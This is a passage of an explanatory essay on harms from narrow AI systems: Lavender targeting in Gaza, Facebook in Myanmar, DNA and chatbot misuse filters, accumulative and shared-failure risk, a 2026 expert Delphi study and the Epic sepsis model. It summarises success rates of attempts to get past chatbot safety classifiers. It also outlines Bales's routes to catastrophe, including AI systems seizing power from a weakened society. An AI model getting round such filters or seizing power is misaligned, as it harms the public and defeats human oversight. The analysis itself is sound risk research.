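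Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and outsiders still have to weigh anonymous testimony against an official denial. Other evidence supports at least the officers' claim that the army scores people. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He said the army had used it in 2021 and stressed that humans made the decisions. The lecture does not establish how much checking officers did two years later. The army's rule and the officers' testimony could both be accurate, because requiring independent examination does not guarantee that anyone has time to do it.

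Some defenders accept that the army relied on automation but argue that it had good reason. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, presents Lavender as an inevitable part of the conflict. According to Lebanon24's Arabic summary, *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she argues that the more than 240 hostages and foreign pressure for a shorter war left little time for checking by hand. She also argues that human analysts are biased and make mistakes, and that relying on them alone might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. One of +972's own sources similarly said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

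The comparison with human error is the right one, but it needs an error rate for analysts working on the same cases, which the published accounts do not give. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate, but it found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

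Others think that the attention to AI is misplaced because the killing followed from policy. "Those are human decisions," Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said of the way the army used such systems, in a follow-up article in +972 Magazine. People did decide on the casualty limits, the cut-off and the 20-second check, but the software also removed a practical limit on how many people a bad policy could reach. The commander of Unit 8200 called human staff a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. A former Israeli military chief described going from 50 targets a year to 100 in one day with Habsora, a related system that marks buildings. If sustained for a year, that would be 730 times the old rate. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, adds that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

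### Facebook in Myanmar

A social network runs at least two kinds of narrow system. One ranks posts, partly by how likely each user is to react to them. Another is meant to detect posts that break the rules, such as hate speech. If detection works badly in some language, the ranking system will treat incitement in that language like any other post that attracts reactions.

In Myanmar, these systems covered much of the public conversation. About 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook in 2018, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Marzuki Darusman, who chaired a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters that in the country "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media".

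In August 2017 an armed group from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked police posts and a military base. Myanmar's army responded with a campaign that forced some 700,000 Rohingya to flee, as Washington Free Beacon's *U.N. Calls for Myanmar Generals to Be Tried for Genocide* reported. The UN mission found that the crimes resembled those that had established genocidal intent elsewhere. It considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative.

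The mission's statements about Facebook varied in strength. In March 2018 Darusman said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar and had substantially added to public acrimony and conflict (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). Later that year, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and its response as slow and ineffective. The report did not determine how far posts had led to violence, and called for an independent examination of the question.

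Facebook paid BSR, a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR worked from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control of its report, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Alex Warofka, a Facebook manager, summarised the report as concluding that, before 2018, Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite offline violence (*Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, 2018). News outlets treated this as a confession. A critic on the international law blog Opinio Juris thought the report much blander than the coverage suggested (*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, 2018).

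Weak detection of hate speech in Burmese was part of the failure. Labelling Burmese examples to train a classifier takes people who can read the language. People also typed Burmese in two incompatible encodings, the Unicode standard and an older one called Zawgyi, so the same word could reach the software as two different strings of characters. In a simple classifier like the one at the benefits office, a weight learned for one string would not apply to the other.

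By its own count, Facebook (2018) acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, and found 63% of them before anyone reported them. In the last quarter of 2017, during the exodus, when the danger was greatest, it found 13% this way and relied on complaints for the rest.

Both percentages are shares of the posts that Facebook eventually dealt with. They leave out posts that neither the software nor a user reported, so they don't measure the miss rate. The benefits office doesn't see its 800 misses either, but it could find them by reading its unflagged letters. To estimate how much hate speech stayed up, Facebook would have needed Burmese readers to check a random sample of ordinary posts.

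There are serious reasons not to blame Facebook's software for the violence. The consultancy BSR pointed to the lack of rule of law, low digital literacy and a minority of users who set out to incite violence in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). According to an article on the peace-studies site Transcend, The New York Times reported in October 2018 that Myanmar's military had itself used Facebook for years to spread hate propaganda and false news. The army also had troops and could have burned villages without any social network.

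These facts weaken the claim that Facebook caused the expulsions, but detection could still have mattered. An army that spends years on propaganda presumably expects to gain something from it. With working detection, Facebook would have removed some of that propaganda and could have learned that the campaign existed. It removed accounts and pages in August and October 2018, a year after most of the refugees had left. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) records the company's admission that it had been "too slow to act". It is not known how many lives faster action would have saved.

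### Filters on DNA orders and chatbots

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff review any matches before the company makes the DNA. Much of this software isn't machine learning, because it matches sequences instead of learning from examples, but it serves the same purpose as a safeguard classifier. The misuse filters on a chatbot are trained classifiers. They check users' requests, the model's replies or both, and block those that appear to seek or give dangerous help, such as help with work on weapons.

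A miss by such a filter can lead to harm only because the company behind it can make the DNA or the model behind it can answer the question. A miss rate that is unimportant for a weak model would be serious for one with real expertise in biology. A provider that puts a stronger model behind its filter therefore makes the filter more critical, even if the filter itself doesn't change.

Published tests suggest that these filters work well but miss some cases. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that about one in twenty artificial attempts to get dangerous help from a model succeeded with its classifiers in place, compared with about six in seven without them. A year later it reported that a newer version wrongly refused only about one ordinary request in 2,000. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that updated tools for screening DNA orders still missed about 3% of the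 test sequences the team considered most likely to be dangerous. Researchers assembled these test sets themselves, so the rates are a rough guide to performance in real use.

The filter's 5% miss rate is half the letter classifier's. But suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests in a month, and 20 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon (both numbers are invented). At the published rates, the filter would stop 19 of the 20, let one through to the model, and flag about 5,000 harmless requests. Fewer than one flag in 250 would be correct, compared with three in five at the benefits office. Anyone reviewing the flags would spend nearly all their time on harmless requests from people such as students, novelists and nurses, and could easily approve one of the 19 by mistake.

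Whether that twentieth request leads to mass harm depends on several further steps:

expected disasters = serious attempts × miss rate × chance that a missed attempt ends in disaster

People disagree about the last factor, which includes whether the model's answer is correct, whether the person can carry out the laboratory work and whether anyone notices in time. Someone who thinks the danger is overstated can put this factor close to zero for almost all users, in which case even a poor filter adds little risk. In his reply to the toxicity study, von Csefalvay argues that controlling access to software would be no obstacle to a determined adversary with scientists and a laboratory. He is probably right about such adversaries, since they need the software least. But filters may still matter for people who lack expertise, because they would gain the most from what the filters block.

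The last factor may also change over time. In its 2026 report, the working group advising the OPCW considered the effects of combining software that plans how to make chemicals with laboratories that carry out work remotely. The group warned that watching for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, as authorities have traditionally done, may then give them only partial information. It discussed having software vendors verify their users' identities, test models for dangerous abilities before release and screen out attempts to design prohibited chemicals. Filters would then do some of the work of preventing chemical weapons that customs officers and suppliers do now. The group also found that vendors' safeguards differ markedly, and it recommended that the OPCW keep a list of vendors, paying special attention to platforms that anyone can use without verification.

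### Position, not intelligence

These systems differ in almost every way, but the danger of each comes from what its output leads to, how many people it reaches and what would otherwise have stopped the harm. A chess program's moves affect nothing beyond the board, however well it plays. Lavender, as the officers described it, had the much simpler task of sorting people by their resemblance to those on a list, but its scores could lead to an air strike within hours.

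This explanation only partly fits the toxicity model, because the model's danger also depends on what it has learned about chemistry. If its predictions were no better than guesses, redirecting the software would produce a useless list. A narrow system can therefore be far from general intelligence and still be capable enough within its one subject for that capability to matter. The company had used the same predictions for years to screen out harmful drug candidates, and they became a concern only when its researchers redirected the software.

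Improving a model does not necessarily make its role less dangerous. Better detection of hate speech in Burmese would have helped in Myanmar because the harm there came partly from posts the system missed. A more accurate Lavender would have marked fewer civilians, but the army's casualty limits would have stayed the same, and the army might have used the higher accuracy to justify even less checking. Similarly, a credit-scoring model that makes few mistakes at one bank has a different role once most of a country's banks rely on it.

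## Whether unfair and unreliable systems can add up to a catastrophe

A deployer applies the screen to one system at a time, so a thousand systems could each pass without anyone examining their combined effect. Some researchers think that effect could be catastrophic even if no single system is dangerous.

Unfair and unreliable systems might add up to a catastrophe in two ways. One is accumulation, in which many kinds of harm build up over years, make one another worse, and weaken the institutions that would normally deal with them. Accumulation has no single cause that anyone could remove. The other is shared failure, in which many organisations use the same model or the same data and make the same mistake at the same time. This can happen in a day, but it usually has a source that someone can find.

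### Harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. With accumulative risks, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, sets out a related argument step by step. His standard for a catastrophe is stricter than the MIT survey's or California's, because he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. The argument has three claims:

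- AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause a catastrophe or to be one.

For the first claim, Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Unreliable narrow systems fall under accidents. He points out that accidents happen without AI too, so AI makes things worse only if it causes more harm than whatever it replaces. That could happen if a system makes more mistakes than people but costs less, or if it makes fewer mistakes but connects so many things that one failure makes them all fail.

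The second claim is the core of the argument. Bales supports it mainly by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to respond to others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health system. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so those with the most power to act may have little reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

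From there he sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain extreme power and keep it. Governments and companies could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody can correct the results. Or AI systems could seize power because society was too weak to resist them, as a healthier one would have.

Bales calls these routes speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to deserve study. He sets aside AI's benefits and acknowledges that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. His third claim could be true even if the catastrophe would have happened without the interactions. Fixing the unfair or unreliable systems that contributed to it would then reduce the harm but not prevent the catastrophe.

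Discrimination is also missing from his list, which he says is not exhaustive. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the argument by describing a loop in which a biased model affects people's lives, the results become training data, and the next model learns a stronger bias. If sentencing software gives members of one group longer prison terms, they may find it harder to rebuild their lives and may reoffend more often. The next version of the software would then learn to rate the group as more dangerous.

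The benefits office could create a small version of this loop by accident if it retrained its classifier on last year's post and treated every unflagged letter as not urgent. The 800 urgent letters that the classifier missed would then be labelled not urgent. Second-language writers sent 10% of the urgent letters (800 of 8,000), but they would have only 8.3% of the examples labelled urgent (600 of 7,200). Their other 200 urgent letters would train the new classifier to treat similar letters as not urgent.

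Bohdal and colleagues compare the growth of bias to compound interest. In their toy model, β is the rate at which AI models amplify bias. If each retraining multiplies a bias by β, then:

bias after n retrainings = starting bias × βⁿ

The bias stays the same if β is 1 and fades if β is below 1. They say β is typically above 1, because earlier experiments found that models amplify the biases in their training data, but they do not estimate it for any system in use. The gap in miss rates at the benefits office is 16.7 percentage points. If β were 1.1, the gap would reach about 43 points after ten retrainings and 112 after twenty, which is impossible because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. Real loops must therefore slow down or stop, and where they stop depends on how the organisation collects its data.

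The loop matters more when several systems disadvantage the same people. Someone who gets worse medical care may do worse at school or at work, and then look like a worse risk to a lender. Bohdal and colleagues argue that this could marginalise whole groups and lead to protests. Institutions short of money or staff may then find it hard to stop using the software. They think this, combined with other pressures such as climate change, could cause unrest and, in severe cases, civil war. If that happened in many countries, it could endanger civilisation.

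The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this chain. The paper cites biased systems used in hiring, mortgage lending, criminal justice and healthcare to support the early steps. Its main example for the step to civil war is Syria, where drought is thought to have contributed to the 2011 uprising. That case supports the idea that several pressures can combine to start a war, but biased software was not one of them. The other precedents, such as the French Revolution, also involved inequality but not AI. Bohdal and colleagues believe that institutions can avoid the severe outcomes with care and further research.

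### Ten lenders with one model

The effect of shared failure is easier to calculate. Suppose people who would all repay a loan apply to each of ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model with the same data and cut-off, the chance is one in ten.

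| | Wrong rejections | People wrongly rejected at least once | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 100,000 | About 65,000 | Practically none |
| Nine lenders share a model, one does not | 100,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| One common model | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The total number of errors is the same in every row. With independent models, most people are wrongly rejected by at least one lender but can borrow from another. With a common model, far fewer people are wrongly rejected, but 10,000 of them cannot get a loan from anyone. A lender that audits its own decisions would find a 10% error rate in all three cases, so it could not tell from its own records which case it was in.

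If just one lender decides independently, the number of people shut out falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Real markets are somewhere between the extremes, because lenders with different models may still buy data from the same credit bureau. An error in a person's credit file can then mislead all of them.

Researchers call reliance on the same algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed mathematically that it can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one organisation using it alone. This can happen without any unexpected shock. Each lender may therefore have good reason to buy the more accurate model, although borrowers and lenders as a whole would do better if lenders used different models.

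Experiments also suggest that shared components concentrate errors on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that models trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech. It found some inputs that every available system got wrong, and improvements in individual systems rarely reduced the number of these shared failures.

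The 10,000 refused loans are still not a catastrophe. It is more dangerous for a financial system if all ten lenders make the opposite error and approve loans that borrowers cannot repay. The lenders then all lose money at the same time, and no healthy lender is left to take over the business of the failing ones. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has also warned that common models and data sources could make markets move together. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

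These warnings describe a weakness rather than a past event, but credit is probably the most credible way for ordinary narrow systems to cause a catastrophe measured in money. The losses in 2008 were far above the MIT survey's threshold of $100 billion, and banks and rating agencies had made the same misjudgements using conventional statistical models. A widely used credit model could repeat that mistake without any new ability.

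The benefits office could also be part of a shared failure. Suppose a hundred offices of the same size buy its classifier, and a faulty update halves the number of urgent letters each one catches. Each office would delay 300 more urgent letters a month, making 30,000 across all of them. For a single office to exceed California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries in that month, more than one in six of its extra delays would have to lead to a death or serious injury. Across all hundred offices, about one in 600 would be enough. Each office could still have passed the screen correctly when it considered only its own letters.

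### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify risks like these in the MIT survey, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes in full. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel of 272 experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

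The experts considered 24 risks but rated severity only for those they said they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among the survey's five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

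The survey's headline figure, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, applies to business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
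| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Discrimination | Below 3.44 | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Unequal performance across groups | Below 3.44 | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Below 3.44 | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |

The paper gives exact severity scores only for the five most severe risks and shows the others in charts, so the ranges in the last three rows are inferred from its general findings. Only five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%. The two fairness risks and lack of robustness, the category closest to reliability harm, are not among those five, so they must be between 5% and 10%.

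The experts' written reasons help explain why the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from unequal performance was as high as 5%. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures alone. Over five years, that adds up to $100 billion, the survey's threshold for catastrophic financial loss. Another expected biased systems in hiring, credit and healthcare to do serious damage, but put 70% on "substantial" harm, 30% on "severe" and 0% on "catastrophic".

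A third expert gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function for certain groups, who then receive fewer transplants. The expert thought this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. Even 900 deaths a year would come to 4,500 over five years, less than half a percent of the survey's threshold of 1 million. The expert also asked what to compare the formula with, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

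According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to choose the highest level that applied. For differential treatment, the scale's top level is "systemic oppression at global scale". At the bottom of the scale, "noticeable bias" counts as negligible and "clear" discrimination as minor. The threefold difference in miss rates at the benefits office would probably belong in one of these two lower levels.

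More importantly, the experts rated whole categories of risk, not individual systems. The discrimination category covers everything from a biased CV filter to a government that deliberately uses AI against a minority. One expert, in giving reasons, mentioned the Uyghurs, immigration enforcement and military targeting. A worldwide estimate for the whole category is not the probability that a particular letter classifier causes a catastrophe. Dividing the estimate by the number of systems would not give that probability either, because a few uses may account for most of the danger.

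Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts specialised in AI risk and had no established record as forecasters, and some had nominated themselves. They rated the areas they worked in, which may be the ones that worry them most. In earlier research, experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard estimates of 10% and 1% would be consistent.

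The figures also provide little evidence for accumulation, despite the long list of risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, it could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The researchers did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the results because the outcomes are probably correlated. Bales's argument also depends on one harm making another worse, which they did not measure.

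### What one deployer can do

Saeri and colleagues argue that for some of the worst risks, such as dangerous capabilities and weapons, action by deployers would be too late or too small to prevent the most severe harm. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but still gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The argument that deployers would act too late applies where the model itself makes the harm possible. An unfair sorting system is different because the deployer often chooses the data, the cut-off and what happens to the people the system misses.

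The benefits office cannot measurably change the chance of a worldwide crisis, but it can prevent its own feedback loop with little extra work. Clerks eventually open every letter, so they can record whether each one was urgent, and the office can retrain the classifier on those records instead of on its old flags. The office would have good reason to do this even if Bales and Bohdal and colleagues were wrong about catastrophe, because a classifier retrained on the old flags would learn to ignore people who need help. The possibility that such harms add up to a catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for fairness and reliability work that the office should already be doing, but it doesn't give the office a separate risk to manage.

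To guard against shared failure, the office can ask its supplier how many others use the same model and whether they all receive updates on the same day. If they do, the office can test each update on old letters first, or keep the previous version ready. It should ask the same questions about the tools it uses to check for unfairness. One expert in the Delphi study said that many developers switch on a cloud provider's bias detection and trust it to work. If that tool misses some kind of bias, everyone who relies on it will miss it too.

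A lender has more influence than the office because it can give some wrongly rejected applicants another chance by keeping an independent model. But it may lose money if the common model is more accurate, and most of the benefit goes to people its competitors turned away, whom it cannot identify. Under US guidance, banks should consider the combined risk from their own models, but only someone who can compare applicants' records across all ten lenders, probably a regulator, could find the 10,000 people whom every lender rejects.

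## Measuring harm from unreliable output

Finding the people whom ten lenders all reject may take a regulator, but any deployer can measure the harm from its own system's errors. The benefits office's classifier misses 800 urgent letters a year. To decide how much to spend on reducing that number, the office also needs to know how many of those misses end with someone losing their home or going without food.

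### From errors to harm in four steps

The office should start by naming the decision the output affects, because this determines which kind of error does the most damage. The office's classifier decides which letters clerks open first, so the serious error is a miss, whereas in fraud detection it is often a false alarm. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Michigan's MIDAS software falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

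The next step is to count misses and false alarms among the office's own recent letters. If clerks record which letters were urgent as they open them, one month's records will contain about 67 misses. Chance could easily make that 51 or 83, so one month's count gives an estimate of roughly 600 to 1,000 misses a year. Clerks know which pile a letter came from, which may influence their judgement, so a colleague should reread a mixed sample without knowing the piles. An organisation that never looks at its unflagged cases would have to draw a large random sample of them, because misses are rare among unflagged cases. In 2,000 unflagged letters, the office would expect to find only eight or nine.

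The office then has to find out what happened to the people whose letters it missed. It could telephone 100 of them two months later, along with 100 people whose urgent letters it opened on time. It needs the second group because some people lose their homes even after a prompt reply. Suppose 14 people in the first group and 4 in the second suffered serious harm such as eviction. The delay would then account for about 10 in every 100, or one miss in ten. (The comparison is imperfect, since people whose letters are hard to classify may also have other difficulties.)

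The last step is to multiply:

serious harms per year = misses per year × share of misses that cause serious harm

With 800 misses and a share of one in ten, the estimate is 80 serious harms a year. But these results come from small samples of 100, so the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 18%. The office should therefore calculate the total across a similar range.

| Share of late replies that cause serious harm | With the classifier (800 late replies) | Without it (8,000 late replies) |
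|---|---|---|
| One in fifty | 16 | 160 |
| One in ten | 80 | 800 |
| One in five | 160 | 1,600 |

The total is ten times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, although the classifier makes the same number of errors in both. Telephoning more claimants would narrow this range, but testing the classifier more precisely would do little to narrow it.

The office can sometimes make a decision without narrowing the range. At about a minute each, the 4,800 false alarms take up 80 hours of clerks' time a year. Suppose a lower cut-off would double the false alarms and catch 200 more urgent letters. The extra 80 hours of work would prevent 20 serious harms if the share is one in ten, or 4 if it is one in fifty. Even at one in fifty, preventing a serious harm such as an eviction would take only 20 hours of work, so the lower cut-off is worth choosing, provided that the extra letters do not delay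 clerks in reaching the urgent ones.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A missed case can therefore be fatal, and many US hospitals use software to warn staff early. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses a form of logistic regression, the same type of formula as the simple letter classifier, and scores each patient every 15 minutes.

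*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With the cut-off at a score of 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and caught the other 843, so only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

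If the hospital had issued alerts for a random 18% of stays, it would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 33%, less than twice as many. The letter classifier flags 6% of letters and catches 90% of the urgent ones, fifteen times as many as flagging 6% at random would catch.

Doctors were already treating most of the patients whose sepsis the model caught. According to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find one such patient.

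Epic had reported a much better area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83, than the 0.63 the Michigan researchers found. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis during development. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the developers had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. He thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals and patients,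 though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

A later evaluation of 77,000 adults found a similar problem. The model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions it had made after patients received tests or treatment for sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses.

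In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied to the 2021 results that a higher cut-off would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher cut-off would not have caught any of the cases the model missed, and the model would probably have missed more.

### Version 2 and the evidence up to 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had each retrained it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

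| | Version 1, 2021 study | Version 2, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC found by researchers | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60%, fixed by the researchers |
| Precision | 12% | 13% to 26% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But the 2026 study also ran version 1 on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site. This time, the results were broadly in line with Epic's own figures.

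To compare the sites, the researchers set each cut-off so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The cut-off was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's could miss far more cases or get far more false alarms than it expected. Even with a cut-off set for their own site, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

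The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. No model could have given much warning for these patients, but a hospital planning its staffing still needs to know about them.

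In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of its sepsis model and 95 were using version 2. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools performed worse in real hospitals than Epic had reported. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the sepsis model's average AUC as 0.65 and quotes Epic's reply that most of the studies covered first-generation models. That is a fair defence of version 2, but the findings still matter for patients in hospitals that use version 1.

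An inaccurate model can still help patients when the hospital arranges for someone to act on its alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For one group, staff received a warning flag and a pharmacist received an automatic notice. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. Patients in the first group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the flag came from Epic's model and the trial ran from August to December 2019, before version 2 existed.

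The evidence on deaths is less certain. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, covers 14,254 encounters at one health system after staff began to see the model's output. Of these patients, 1.21% died in hospital, compared with an expected 1.82%, a difference of about 87 deaths. But the study was not randomized, and the expected figure came from models trained on earlier patients, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the difference.

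### Why a test score can mislead

A deployer that has not counted its own errors may have only the supplier's test score to rely on. Even an accurately reported score can be misleading if the test cases differ from the cases that matter in use. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and found an AUC of 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. These many easy cases raised the overall score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The benefits office could raise its own test score in the same way by adding thousands of change-of-address forms to the test.

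The way a model is scored can also differ from the way it is used. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method takes one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. But a nurse on the ward does not know when those eight hours have started. When the predictions were scored hour by hour instead, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

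They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to limit interruptions to staff. The AUC then fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts caused later ones that mattered to be muted. The researchers used Epic's general version without retraining it on local patients. At the four sites in the 2026 validation, which had retrained the model, the AUC for individual predictions looking 12 hours ahead was 0.75 to 0.85. The fall is not always so large, but a hospital should ask which method produced the figure it is given.

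A score can also go out of date because of drift, which is a change in the inputs or their meaning that makes a trained model less accurate. A new benefit would bring the office letters with many words for which its classifier has no weights. A shorter deadline for appeals could make a letter urgent when one with the same wording was previously ordinary. If drift halved the number of urgent letters the classifier caught, there would be 3,600 more delays a year and, at one serious harm per ten delays, 360 more serious harms.

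Drift affects systems at different speeds. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's accuracy every week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, although they had trained it on patients from early 2023. This is reassuring for one health system over less than six months. We can infer little from it about benefits letters, because a government can change its rules overnight, whereas the physical signs of sepsis change much more slowly.

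Staff can change the data too when they act on a system's output. In the 2026 validation, a patient counted as having sepsis partly because a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore have helped make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy, though they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the sites introduced it.

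### Reviewers who defer to the output

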